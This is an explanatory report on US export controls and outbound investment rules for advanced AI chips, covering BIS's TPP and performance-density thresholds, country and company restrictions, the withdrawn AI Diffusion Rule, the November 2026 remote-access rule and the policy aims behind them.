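# Designing AI export controls: restrictions by recipient, by end use and on outbound investment

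## How export controls and investment rules work

An export control requires government permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Governments have long applied such controls to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to train and run advanced AI models, mainly to keep those chips from China. It has since added an outbound investment rule, which bans U.S. investors from putting money into certain foreign companies or requires them to report such investments.

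American rules matter well outside America because US companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, and because the foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that factories abroad make with US technology or equipment. An exporter in Taipei therefore has to follow the US controls when selling such goods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act frees BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before a rule takes effect. BIS often issues an "interim final rule", which is binding from its effective date, and takes comments afterwards. Companies complained about the speed of the October 2022 rule, and BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

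### Four questions about a shipment

An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will get it and what they will use it for. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) uses the same four elements to describe the scope of US controls on foreign-made goods, with each rule targeting some combination of them.

An exporter first looks up the item in the Commerce Control List, which gives every controlled item a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. The exporter finds the right code by comparing the chip's specifications with numerical thresholds.

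BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains arms-embargoed countries, including China, and two wider groups, D:1 and D:4, cover other countries of security concern. BIS can also add individual countries to the list of restricted destinations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to a US-headquartered company.

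A recipient-based control restricts exports according to who receives the item. The best-known example is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. Controls can also depend on who owns the recipient. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance that applies the licence requirement for advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate. Exporting such a chip to a Chinese company's office in Germany therefore requires a licence, even though exporting it to a German hospital does not.

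End-use controls, which depend on what the item will be used for, are the hardest to apply because the exporter has to predict what somebody else will do with it. They typically apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. Exporters have to look out for "red flags", circumstances that suggest an improper use, user or destination. BIS publishes lists of these red flags and added eight in the December 2024 rule.

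### From application to licence

A troubling answer to any one of the four questions is enough to require a licence. The exporter may still avoid this requirement through a licence exception, a standing permission for a defined kind of transaction. The October 2023 rule created one for certain chips. According to National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the exporter notifies BIS of a planned shipment to China or another arms-embargoed country, and the government has 25 days to allow it or require a licence.

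Otherwise the exporter applies through BIS's online system, SNAP-R. For AI chips, the application must state the combined computing power of everything in the shipment, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. BIS then decides with other agencies, normally the departments of defence, state and energy.

Agencies judge a licence application under a review policy, which often matters more than the licence requirement. Under a presumption of approval, the exporter can expect a licence unless the agencies find a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial reverses this. Case-by-case review has no stated presumption either way. In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a presumption of approval for chips going to most of the newly covered countries, and a presumption of denial for arms-embargoed countries, Macau, and companies headquartered in any of these places.

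License review policy affects whether companies apply at all. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, and comparable products from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, provided the exporter certifies that certain conditions are met. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) forecasts 100 more applications a year as a result, on the grounds that companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. A count of refusals will therefore understate how much trade a presumption of denial prevents, since companies never apply for licenses for much of that trade.

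BIS can respond to an application by granting a licence, often with conditions, or by issuing a notice of "intent to deny", which precedes a refusal. It can also return the application "without action", which neither approves nor denies it, or leave it pending. Outsiders have trouble learning how often each of these happens. When a commenter asked for the statistics, BIS answered that the law generally bars it from disclosing licensing information unless the responsible committees of Congress request it or BIS finds that release would serve the national interest.

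### Why the controls centre on chips

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, and people can move. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects, and developers need so many that smuggling a few in a suitcase makes little difference. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and running it for the public can take thousands more.

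Few companies can make such chips, so a government that can influence a handful of firms can influence most of the supply. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Nvidia designs the H200 but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company produces it. Governments can also limit the quantity exported, because chips, unlike algorithms, can be counted. The same analysis cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold around two million H200s in the United States. The January 2026 rule caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what US customers have received.

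The United States briefly tried to control AI models directly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered certain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, but BIS never enforced it and removed the control on weights in November 2026. Restricting chips remains an indirect way to control models, and it slows a developer only to the extent that they cannot get the same result with fewer or weaker chips.

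### How BIS measures a chip

BIS measures computing power as total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's highest theoretical rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of the computation in an AI model. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, and the result usually equals the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Including it puts fast, low-precision arithmetic on the same scale as slower, more precise arithmetic. For example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers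 has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

For the standard H200, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That speed assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data and so doubles its nominal rate. BIS counts only the rate without it:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979

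1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same total, which the South China Morning Post also reports, citing the research firm Bernstein. The halving is easy to miss, but without it the H200 would come out at 31,664, above the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review of sales to China.

If BIS limited only TPP, a buyer could get around the limit by combining many small chips that each stay under it. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. There are two controlled tiers, and a chip falls into a tier if it meets either of that tier's two tests.

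| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A data center chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of about 6.7, which puts it in the upper tier. With 500 square millimetres, its density is 4 and it falls in the lower tier. With 800 square millimetres, its density is 2.5 and neither tier applies. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800, which excludes most gaming hardware.

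The H200 is controlled without such a calculation because its TPP is 3.3 times 4,800, the level that is enough by itself. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says the H200 is almost ten times over the threshold, which is consistent with the lower figure of 1,600.

### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

Before October 2022, US controls on chips for China depended largely on who the buyer was, so a Chinese technology company that was not on a restricted list could buy the best AI chips. BIS regarded this as a gap because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove the barriers between civilian research and the armed forces. The October 2022 rule based controls on the chip itself and applied them to any buyer in China. It also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips.

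That rule applied only to chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies used it for AI training without significant problems. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and introduced one based on performance density. To address shipments routed through third countries, the same rule extended the licence requirement to more destinations and, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes, applied it worldwide to companies with headquarters in the countries of concern.

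China could still try to make the chips itself. To limit this, the December 2024 rule extended controls to more kinds of chipmaking equipment, including some made in foreign factories, and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. BIS added Chinese companies to the Entity List the same day.

Each revision made the rules harder to follow. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 version, and that others would refuse lawful business to be safe. BIS disagreed in 2023, but in the December 2024 rule it conceded that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls". Sparing ordinary trade makes the rules more complex, and that complexity gives chip designers and buyers more limits to work around.

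### Rules on money

An American venture fund that buys a stake in a Chinese AI company exports nothing, so export controls do not cover the purchase. The company gets money, which it might have found elsewhere, and often gets help that is harder to replace, such as advice from people who have built similar businesses, introductions to customers and recruits, and the standing that comes with a well-known backer. Outbound investment rules are meant to stop or expose the transfer of this money and help. They differ from the older and more familiar screening of inbound investment, in which a government examines foreign purchases of its own companies.

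The procedures also differ. An exporter asks for permission and waits, whereas an investor under the US investment programme works out whether a deal is banned, requires notification or is unrestricted, and bears the consequences of a mistake. The Treasury Department runs the programme, and the COINS Act has been its statutory basis since December 2025.

The roles of Commerce and Treasury overlap more than they appear to. BIS issued the November 2026 chip rule, but its announcement (BIS, 2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. The announcement also uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence.

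### A sale in Malaysia

Most of these rules apply to the following hypothetical transaction. A Malaysian data center operator buys 10,000 H200 chips and rents 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The 10,000 chips have a combined TPP of 158,320,000, the kind of total a licence application must state. The rented chips account for 15,832,000 of it.

The item is in the upper tier and the destination is one of the five countries added in November 2026. The recipient is less obvious. The operator is Malaysian and keeps all the chips in its own building, while its customer has a Singapore address and a Chinese parent. The customer never takes delivery of anything, but sends its work over a network and gets results back. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm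 Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that position by making such rentals, above a certain size, a controlled end use of the chips.

No American buys a share in any of the three companies, so the outbound investment rule does not apply. If a California fund financed the Chinese parent's AI work, it would have to examine that investment under the Treasury's rules, even if the parent never used an American chip.

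## Choosing what the controls are for

A government needs to know what its chip controls are for before it can say whom they should cover or tell whether they are working. American officials have offered several purposes since 2022, sometimes in a single sentence. When BIS announced its rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, it described the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive technology from those who would use it against national security. An official deciding a licence application needs to know which purpose comes first, because promoting adoption is a reason to sell chips and protecting security is a reason to withhold them.

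Governments have four main aims for these controls: keeping chips out of weapons and intelligence work, slowing all of a rival's work on frontier AI (its most capable models), keeping other countries dependent on the controlling country's technology, and preventing surveillance and human rights abuses.

### Weapons and intelligence work

Export controls have traditionally aimed to keep useful goods away from foreign armies and spies, and a narrow rule can do this. Such a rule has to cover armed forces, intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and their contractors, including front companies in third countries. The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists the uses that worry US officials: weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation.

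Other trade can continue. A Shanghai hospital may buy a chip that a missile laboratory could also use, provided the chip stays in the hospital. The November rule makes a similar allowance for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

Export controls may not stop a weapons laboratory from getting the chips it needs, because it may not need many. Running a finished model for a few hundred analysts takes far fewer chips than training one. Suppose a country would import a million chips a year without controls, and smugglers still bring in 50,000 a year under controls. The controls have cut supply by 95 percent, but the army can claim chips first and may still get all it wanted. It is also hard to confirm that the controls are working, because the evidence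 would be a lack of chips in secret programmes.

Exempting civilian buyers is risky too if their government can make them share what they have, as US officials feared under China's policy of military-civil fusion.

### A rival's frontier AI

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser set out the broader aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had to revisit its premise of keeping "relative" advantages in key technologies. Its earlier "sliding scale" approach had required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead.

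The two standards produce very different thresholds over time. Suppose the best chip has a TPP of 19,200, four times the 4,800 at which BIS's upper tier begins, and the best chip's performance doubles every two years. A government content to stay two doublings ahead would keep raising its threshold, which would reach 19,200 after four years. Exporters could then sell the H200, with its TPP of 15,832, without a licence. A government that wants the largest possible lead would leave the threshold at 4,800, and after four years the best chip would have 16 times that TPP. BIS has kept the threshold at 4,800 since 2022.

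A rule with this aim has to cover all organisations in the rival country that could train or run advanced models, their foreign subsidiaries, and the data centers that rent chips to them. The stated use matters much less, because a company that trains a large model for customer service learns most of what it would need to train one for something else. But the rule can exempt small quantities and weak chips, and it can still work despite some smuggling. If the country's AI industry needs a million chips, smuggling in 50,000 would leave it 950,000 short, even though that many might be enough for an army.

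Success would mean that the target country has fewer chips, smaller training runs, and models that trail the leader's by more months than they otherwise would. But if officials aim only for a lead "as large as possible", they can't tell when it is large enough to stop or too small to justify the controls. To make the aim testable, they have to name a figure, such as a lead of twelve months.

The November 2026 rule belongs mainly under this aim. BIS wrote that the rule would undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips, and justified this by citing the military and intelligence uses of such models. The exemption for recommender systems fits that justification better than it fits the restriction, since a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model.

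John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, welcomed the rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race". He added in the committee's statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), that the most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Since January, however, BIS has considered H200 sales to China case by case. That policy is closer to the sliding scale than to Sullivan's standard, because it can allow China a good chip as long as Americans have better ones.

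### Dependence on one's own technology

A country that builds its data centers around American chips and trains its engineers to use them will find it expensive to switch. Its supplier gains revenue and influence over technical standards, and can threaten to cut off supply. A government that wants these advantages will promote exports and refuse them only in exceptional cases.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting the full AI "stack", from chips to applications, to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". CM Trade Law's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the plan does not define this alliance, so the most important question about recipients, which countries qualify, remains open. In the plan's introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, three of the president's senior advisers, wrote of "the President's vision of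 global AI dominance". An executive order of the same month, quoted by CyberScoop, set the goal of getting American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide.

The order created the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department opened to proposals in April 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the terms. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications. Commerce presumes that the hardware is American enough if US content makes up at least 51 percent of its value. No member or subcontractor may come from a country of concern, and the package may not include open-weight models (models anyone can download) developed by a company from such a country. Commerce made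 one concession to governments that want their own AI industry. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in its home country.

Commerce promotes the packages it selects and may give their licence applications priority, but does not guarantee approval. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). By mid-November Commerce had picked a first batch of 33, according to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) from the Chinese newswire 财联社, and planned to take proposals for specific foreign opportunities from 30 November.

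The program's success depends on how many buyers chose American systems when they would otherwise have chosen something else, and none of those numbers measures that. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should practise economic statecraft rather than approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The call for proposals already partly reflected this view, because it favoured markets where US help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and a rival's. But it also allowed Commerce to select a package for any market, and to select every proposal it found to be in the national interest, so a company already sure of a sale could still qualify.

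A deal with Qatar better illustrates dependence in practice. On 23 November 2026 Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that US companies operate. If exports reach both limits, US companies will run two thirds of the chips. The terms include security requirements for physical and remote access, and operators must check who their customers are.

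A rule meant to keep customers dependent on the exporter's technology can allow nearly all civilian uses. It mainly has to stop customers from passing chips to a rival or helping the rival build a competing stack. Some advocates would even sell to the rival, arguing that Chinese chipmakers lose customers when Chinese developers work with Nvidia's chips. That argument is part of the dispute over H200 sales to China.

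### Surveillance and human rights abuses

In his speech, Sullivan also mentioned preventing competitors from using American technologies "against us or their own people". BIS had already acted on the concern about governments using them against their own people in October 2019, when it put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The organisations included police bureaus, the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition company SenseTime.

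If the purpose is to limit surveillance, the relevant recipients are police forces, security ministries and their suppliers in any country, including friendly ones. The relevant uses include tracking people by their faces and monitoring their messages in bulk. A threshold based on computing power would not identify these recipients or uses well, because recognising faces on video takes much less computing than training a frontier model, and ordinary gaming hardware can do it. The controls would also have to cover cameras and software, but they could leave out a large cluster of chips that a drug company uses to study proteins, even in China.

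A government also has to choose between two goals. It may want fewer people to be tracked, which requires the police to have no other supplier. Or it may want its own companies to take no part. That goal is more modest, but a single government can achieve it by refusing the sale, even if the police buy the same system elsewhere.

### When denial can work

Refusing to sell chips sets back a weapons programme or an AI industry only if the target has to go without them. The government therefore needs influence over nearly all the suppliers, because one large supplier outside its reach can replace the lost supply. Leading AI chips meet this condition today because so few companies make them, but surveillance cameras do not.

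Controls also work only if the target is slow to find substitutes. It may make its own chips, use a larger number of weaker ones, or write software that needs less computing. Sullivan said that sanctions had forced Russia's army to put "chips from dishwashers" in military equipment. He offered this as proof that controls hurt their target, and they probably did, but it also shows that the army found a substitute. Some weapons work well enough with old, cheap chips, but such chips aren't practical for training a frontier model. Controls on advanced chips are therefore better suited to slowing frontier AI than to disarming an opponent.

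The government must also be able to detect the flow of goods. Ten thousand H200s are easier to detect than fifty, which fit in a van, because they draw up to 7 megawatts before cooling and need a building and regular maintenance. Baker McKenzie's *What the New White House AI Action Plan and Executive Order Mean* describes the Action Plan's proposals to make detection easier with location verification on advanced chips and more monitoring in high-risk regions. The plan also recommended controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines, which would slow substitution.

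The last condition is that the benefit outlasts the time the target needs to replace the item. Suppose Chinese chipmakers would take ten years to match American chips if their customers could keep importing them, but only six if a ban gave them a captive market. The ban would keep chips scarce in China for six years. For the four years after that, China would have a domestic supply it would not otherwise have had, and Washington could no longer cut it off. The ban may still be worthwhile if the American lead helps to extend itself, for instance because better AI helps to design the next generation of chips and models, or if the government uses the six years to do something durable, such as securing its networks against attack. Otherwise the ban only postpones the problem and brings about a Chinese competitor four years sooner.

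### When one aim harms another

An official who cares most about keeping customers dependent on American chips would see the same ban as an immediate loss, since it pushes them towards a rival supplier. Even a threat can do this, because customers accept dependence when they expect to keep getting chips. Each time another buyer is cut off, they have a reason to look for a second source. In the November rule, BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. The warning may well deter evasion, but a government considering an American package can also see from it what could happen to it later.

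Selling chips widely makes the other aims harder to achieve. With more chips abroad, there are more places from which they can be diverted to a weapons laboratory. Large sales to a friendly government may also equip its police. The U.S. Department of Commerce published terms for Qatar that cover security and customer checks, but it mentioned no condition on the surveillance of residents.

The Malaysian transaction shows how much the aims differ. A rule written for only one of them would treat the 1,000 chips rented to the Chinese company's subsidiary and the operator's other 9,000 chips roughly as follows.

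| Aim | The 9,000 chips for other customers | The 1,000 rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and intelligence | Allow after checking the customers | Allow unless the Chinese parent has military or intelligence ties |
| Rival's frontier AI | Allow, but watch for more rentals to Chinese companies | Refuse or limit, whatever the parent's business |
| Dependence | Encourage | Probably allow, since the customer stays with American chips |
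| Surveillance and abuses | Check for police and security customers, including Malaysian ones | Allow unless the work involves tracking or repressing people |

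## Restricting by recipient: countries, companies and owners

A government has to define the buyers it wants to restrict in terms an exporter can check. It can restrict a whole country, list specific buyers, or restrict companies based on where they are headquartered or who owns them. A country rule is easy to apply because exporters nearly always know which country a shipment is going to, but it also covers every hospital and university there. A list of specific buyers avoids restricting those institutions, but a listed company can buy through another company that isn't listed.

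### Country groups

The chip rules use the same country groups that BIS uses for all kinds of goods. They cover D:1 (general national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (arms-embargoed countries). Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have needed a licence for advanced chips since October 2023 because both countries are in D:4.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) lists about two dozen countries in D:5, including China, Russia, Iran, Haiti and Zimbabwe. Haiti has no frontier AI industry, but the chip rules cover it because the United States restricts arms sales to it.

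Using an existing list makes a rule quick to write and easy to follow. But if BIS moved a country into D:5 to restrict chips, it would also restrict that country's access to many other goods, and would put a trading partner on the same list as North Korea. To restrict only chips, BIS needs a separate list of countries, and it has tried two very different ones.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Officials believed that chips were reaching China through third countries, and they could not inspect every foreign data center. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the rule as an admission of this limit. The rule aimed to reduce the number of spare chips in circulation so that fewer could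 be diverted to China.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Unlimited, for companies with headquarters in this tier |
| Middle | About 150 countries | Licence required above a small quantity, with a national cap |
| Bottom | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip at the time, has the same TPP as the H200, so the cap came to just under 50,000 chips:

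790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's could have its cap doubled. Buyers could also order up to about 1,700 chips without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the "overwhelming majority" of orders were this small. That may well have been true, but most chips could still have been in larger orders, since one data center operator can buy more chips than a hundred universities.

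Large operators could avoid the national caps by getting BIS's approval in advance. There were two kinds of approval:

- A "universal validated end user" had to have its headquarters in a top-tier country. It could build data centers almost anywhere, but had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep half at home. With a million chips, it could therefore place at most 250,000 in the middle tier, including at most 70,000 in Malaysia.
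- A "national validated end user" could come from any country outside the bottom tier, and its approval covered one named country. It could build up to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s there by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027.

Chips for approved operators did not count towards the national cap either, so a single national validated end user could install more than six times as many chips as its host country's cap allowed. The cap mainly limited operators that had not satisfied BIS about their security, which put pressure on them to do so. CSIS counts 19 requirements for universal status, from reporting where chips were installed to vetting staff.

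The rule also covered model weights, because a thief who copies a finished model needs no chips to train it. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Companies headquartered in top-tier countries could receive the weights without a licence anywhere outside the bottom tier. BIS exempted any model whose developer had published the weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones. CSIS points out that the exemption for published weights gave developers in middle-tier countries a reason to publish theirs, since a model trained on American chips would then be free of American control. China's AI companies already published more open models than any other country's, so the rule might have strengthened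 an ecosystem it was meant to contain.

### Objections and withdrawal

The tiers offended countries that considered themselves allies. The middle tier included Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported US security policy, as well as Greece, Portugal, India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that the same cap applied to every middle-tier country "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia". Because the cap was not adjusted for population, Switzerland could import roughly 150 times as much computing power per person as India. IDSA, an Indian defence institute, complained in *Computational Resource Control* that the methods behind the allocations were unclear.

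Chip companies and cloud providers objected to the lost sales. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that universal validated end users would concentrate on about three large markets, since three countries at 7 percent each would nearly fill the 25 percent they could place in the middle tier, and that smaller countries would get little. It also argued that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to other suppliers, and that the approved companies would use their closeness to regulators to keep rivals out.

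CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most. Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, it put Malaysian data center capacity at 100 megawatts in 2023 and about 3,500 by 2027, with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leasing 628 of those. The American company Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there and would probably have exceeded the 7 percent limit. CSIS also warned that the cap, which was fixed in computing power, would become more restrictive as the needs of a competitive AI industry grew. The cap allowed about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s or about 13,000 of its newer GB300s.

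These objections were strongest as predictions about the long run. CSIS itself thought Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could not replace Nvidia in the short term. It also noted that some countries would gain. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the rule would have let them buy small quantities without one.

The predictions were never tested. In May 2025, about a week before companies had to comply, the Trump administration abandoned the rule and promised "much simpler" guidance, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

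The rule remained in the regulations for those eighteen months. It had incorporated some older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster says companies could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS eventually kept two of them: an exception for companies that develop, make or store chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. In the meantime, the US government negotiated with other governments one at a time. Steptoe warned that such deals could fragment the controls and make diversion to China easier, because each country would have its own terms.

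### Five countries at risk of diversion

The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule has no caps or tiers, and it does not require a licence for Polish or Swiss buyers based on their country alone, although the Diffusion Rule would have covered them.

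The exemption for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States applies only if the exporter reports the shipment. It spares American cloud companies the licence requirement, since they are easier for US courts to reach and have much to lose by breaking the rules. It also gives them an advantage over foreign competitors. If a Californian company and a French one build identical data centers in Malaysia, only the French one needs a licence. The Diffusion Rule would have let both apply for universal status and made both meet the same security standards.

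Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, criticised BIS in *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) for not publishing its evidence against each country. The site noted that a busy port or a growing data center industry does not show that a government tolerates diversion. It also asked whether better enforcement of existing rules could have dealt with much of the problem.

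US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed sent more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who inspected its Indonesian subsidiary found server racks without AI chips.

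The Megaspeed case helps explain why BIS chose Southeast Asian countries, but it has no obvious connection with Brazil. BIS may have intelligence it cannot publish. Even so, a government that doesn't know why it is on the list will struggle to work out how to get off it, which weakens its incentive to improve customs checks.

Restrictions could do great economic harm to third countries such as Malaysia. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor, the state with the most data centers, told Mustaffa that investors had stayed but become choosier, especially about projects that depend on Chinese customers. A former project manager thought that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built.

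That last estimate comes from one anonymous person, who added that some operators had reserved electricity mainly to lock in its price, so part of the capacity may have been speculative. It is also hard to blame the rule for everything, because the Megaspeed affair and the expectation of new controls had already frightened lenders. On 13 November, before BIS released the rule, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stopped.

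The governments concerned have mostly cooperated. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centers more closely. Malaysia's trade minister told operators to obey the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to explain how the licenses would work and what the rule meant for data centers that serve third parties, The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports.

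Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, set a limit to this cooperation on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he told parliament Malaysia could accept US conditions on chips that American companies make there, but would not agree to stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He was discussing local production, not imports of Nvidia chips, but his statement suggests how far Washington can push before a country refuses.

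A smuggler can get around a rule that covers five countries by routing chips through a sixth. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide caps would have made this less useful, but they would have restricted about 150 countries. Under the November rule, BIS has to notice the new route and add the country, and by then the chips may be in China.

### Naming companies

The Entity List is much more precise. BIS and other agencies add an organisation when they decide it threatens US national security or foreign policy. In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, thirteen organisations in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to them, so a foreign factory needs a US licence to supply them with chips.

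The list extends beyond China. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* counts 140 additions in December 2024 across China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

On 24 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its list of restricted companies. In response, Malaysia's trade ministry had the national investment agency tell data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. A government can help more easily when Washington accuses seven companies than when it puts the whole country under suspicion. Other Malaysian operators can also stay in business, although they lose a customer.

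An exporter can search the Entity List for a name in seconds, but a listed company can easily start buying under a new one. BIS estimates that petitioning the government for removal from the list takes 15 hours of paperwork. Registering a new company in Singapore may take less time. Officials must then discover the new company, connect it to the old one and list it separately, and it keeps buying until they do.

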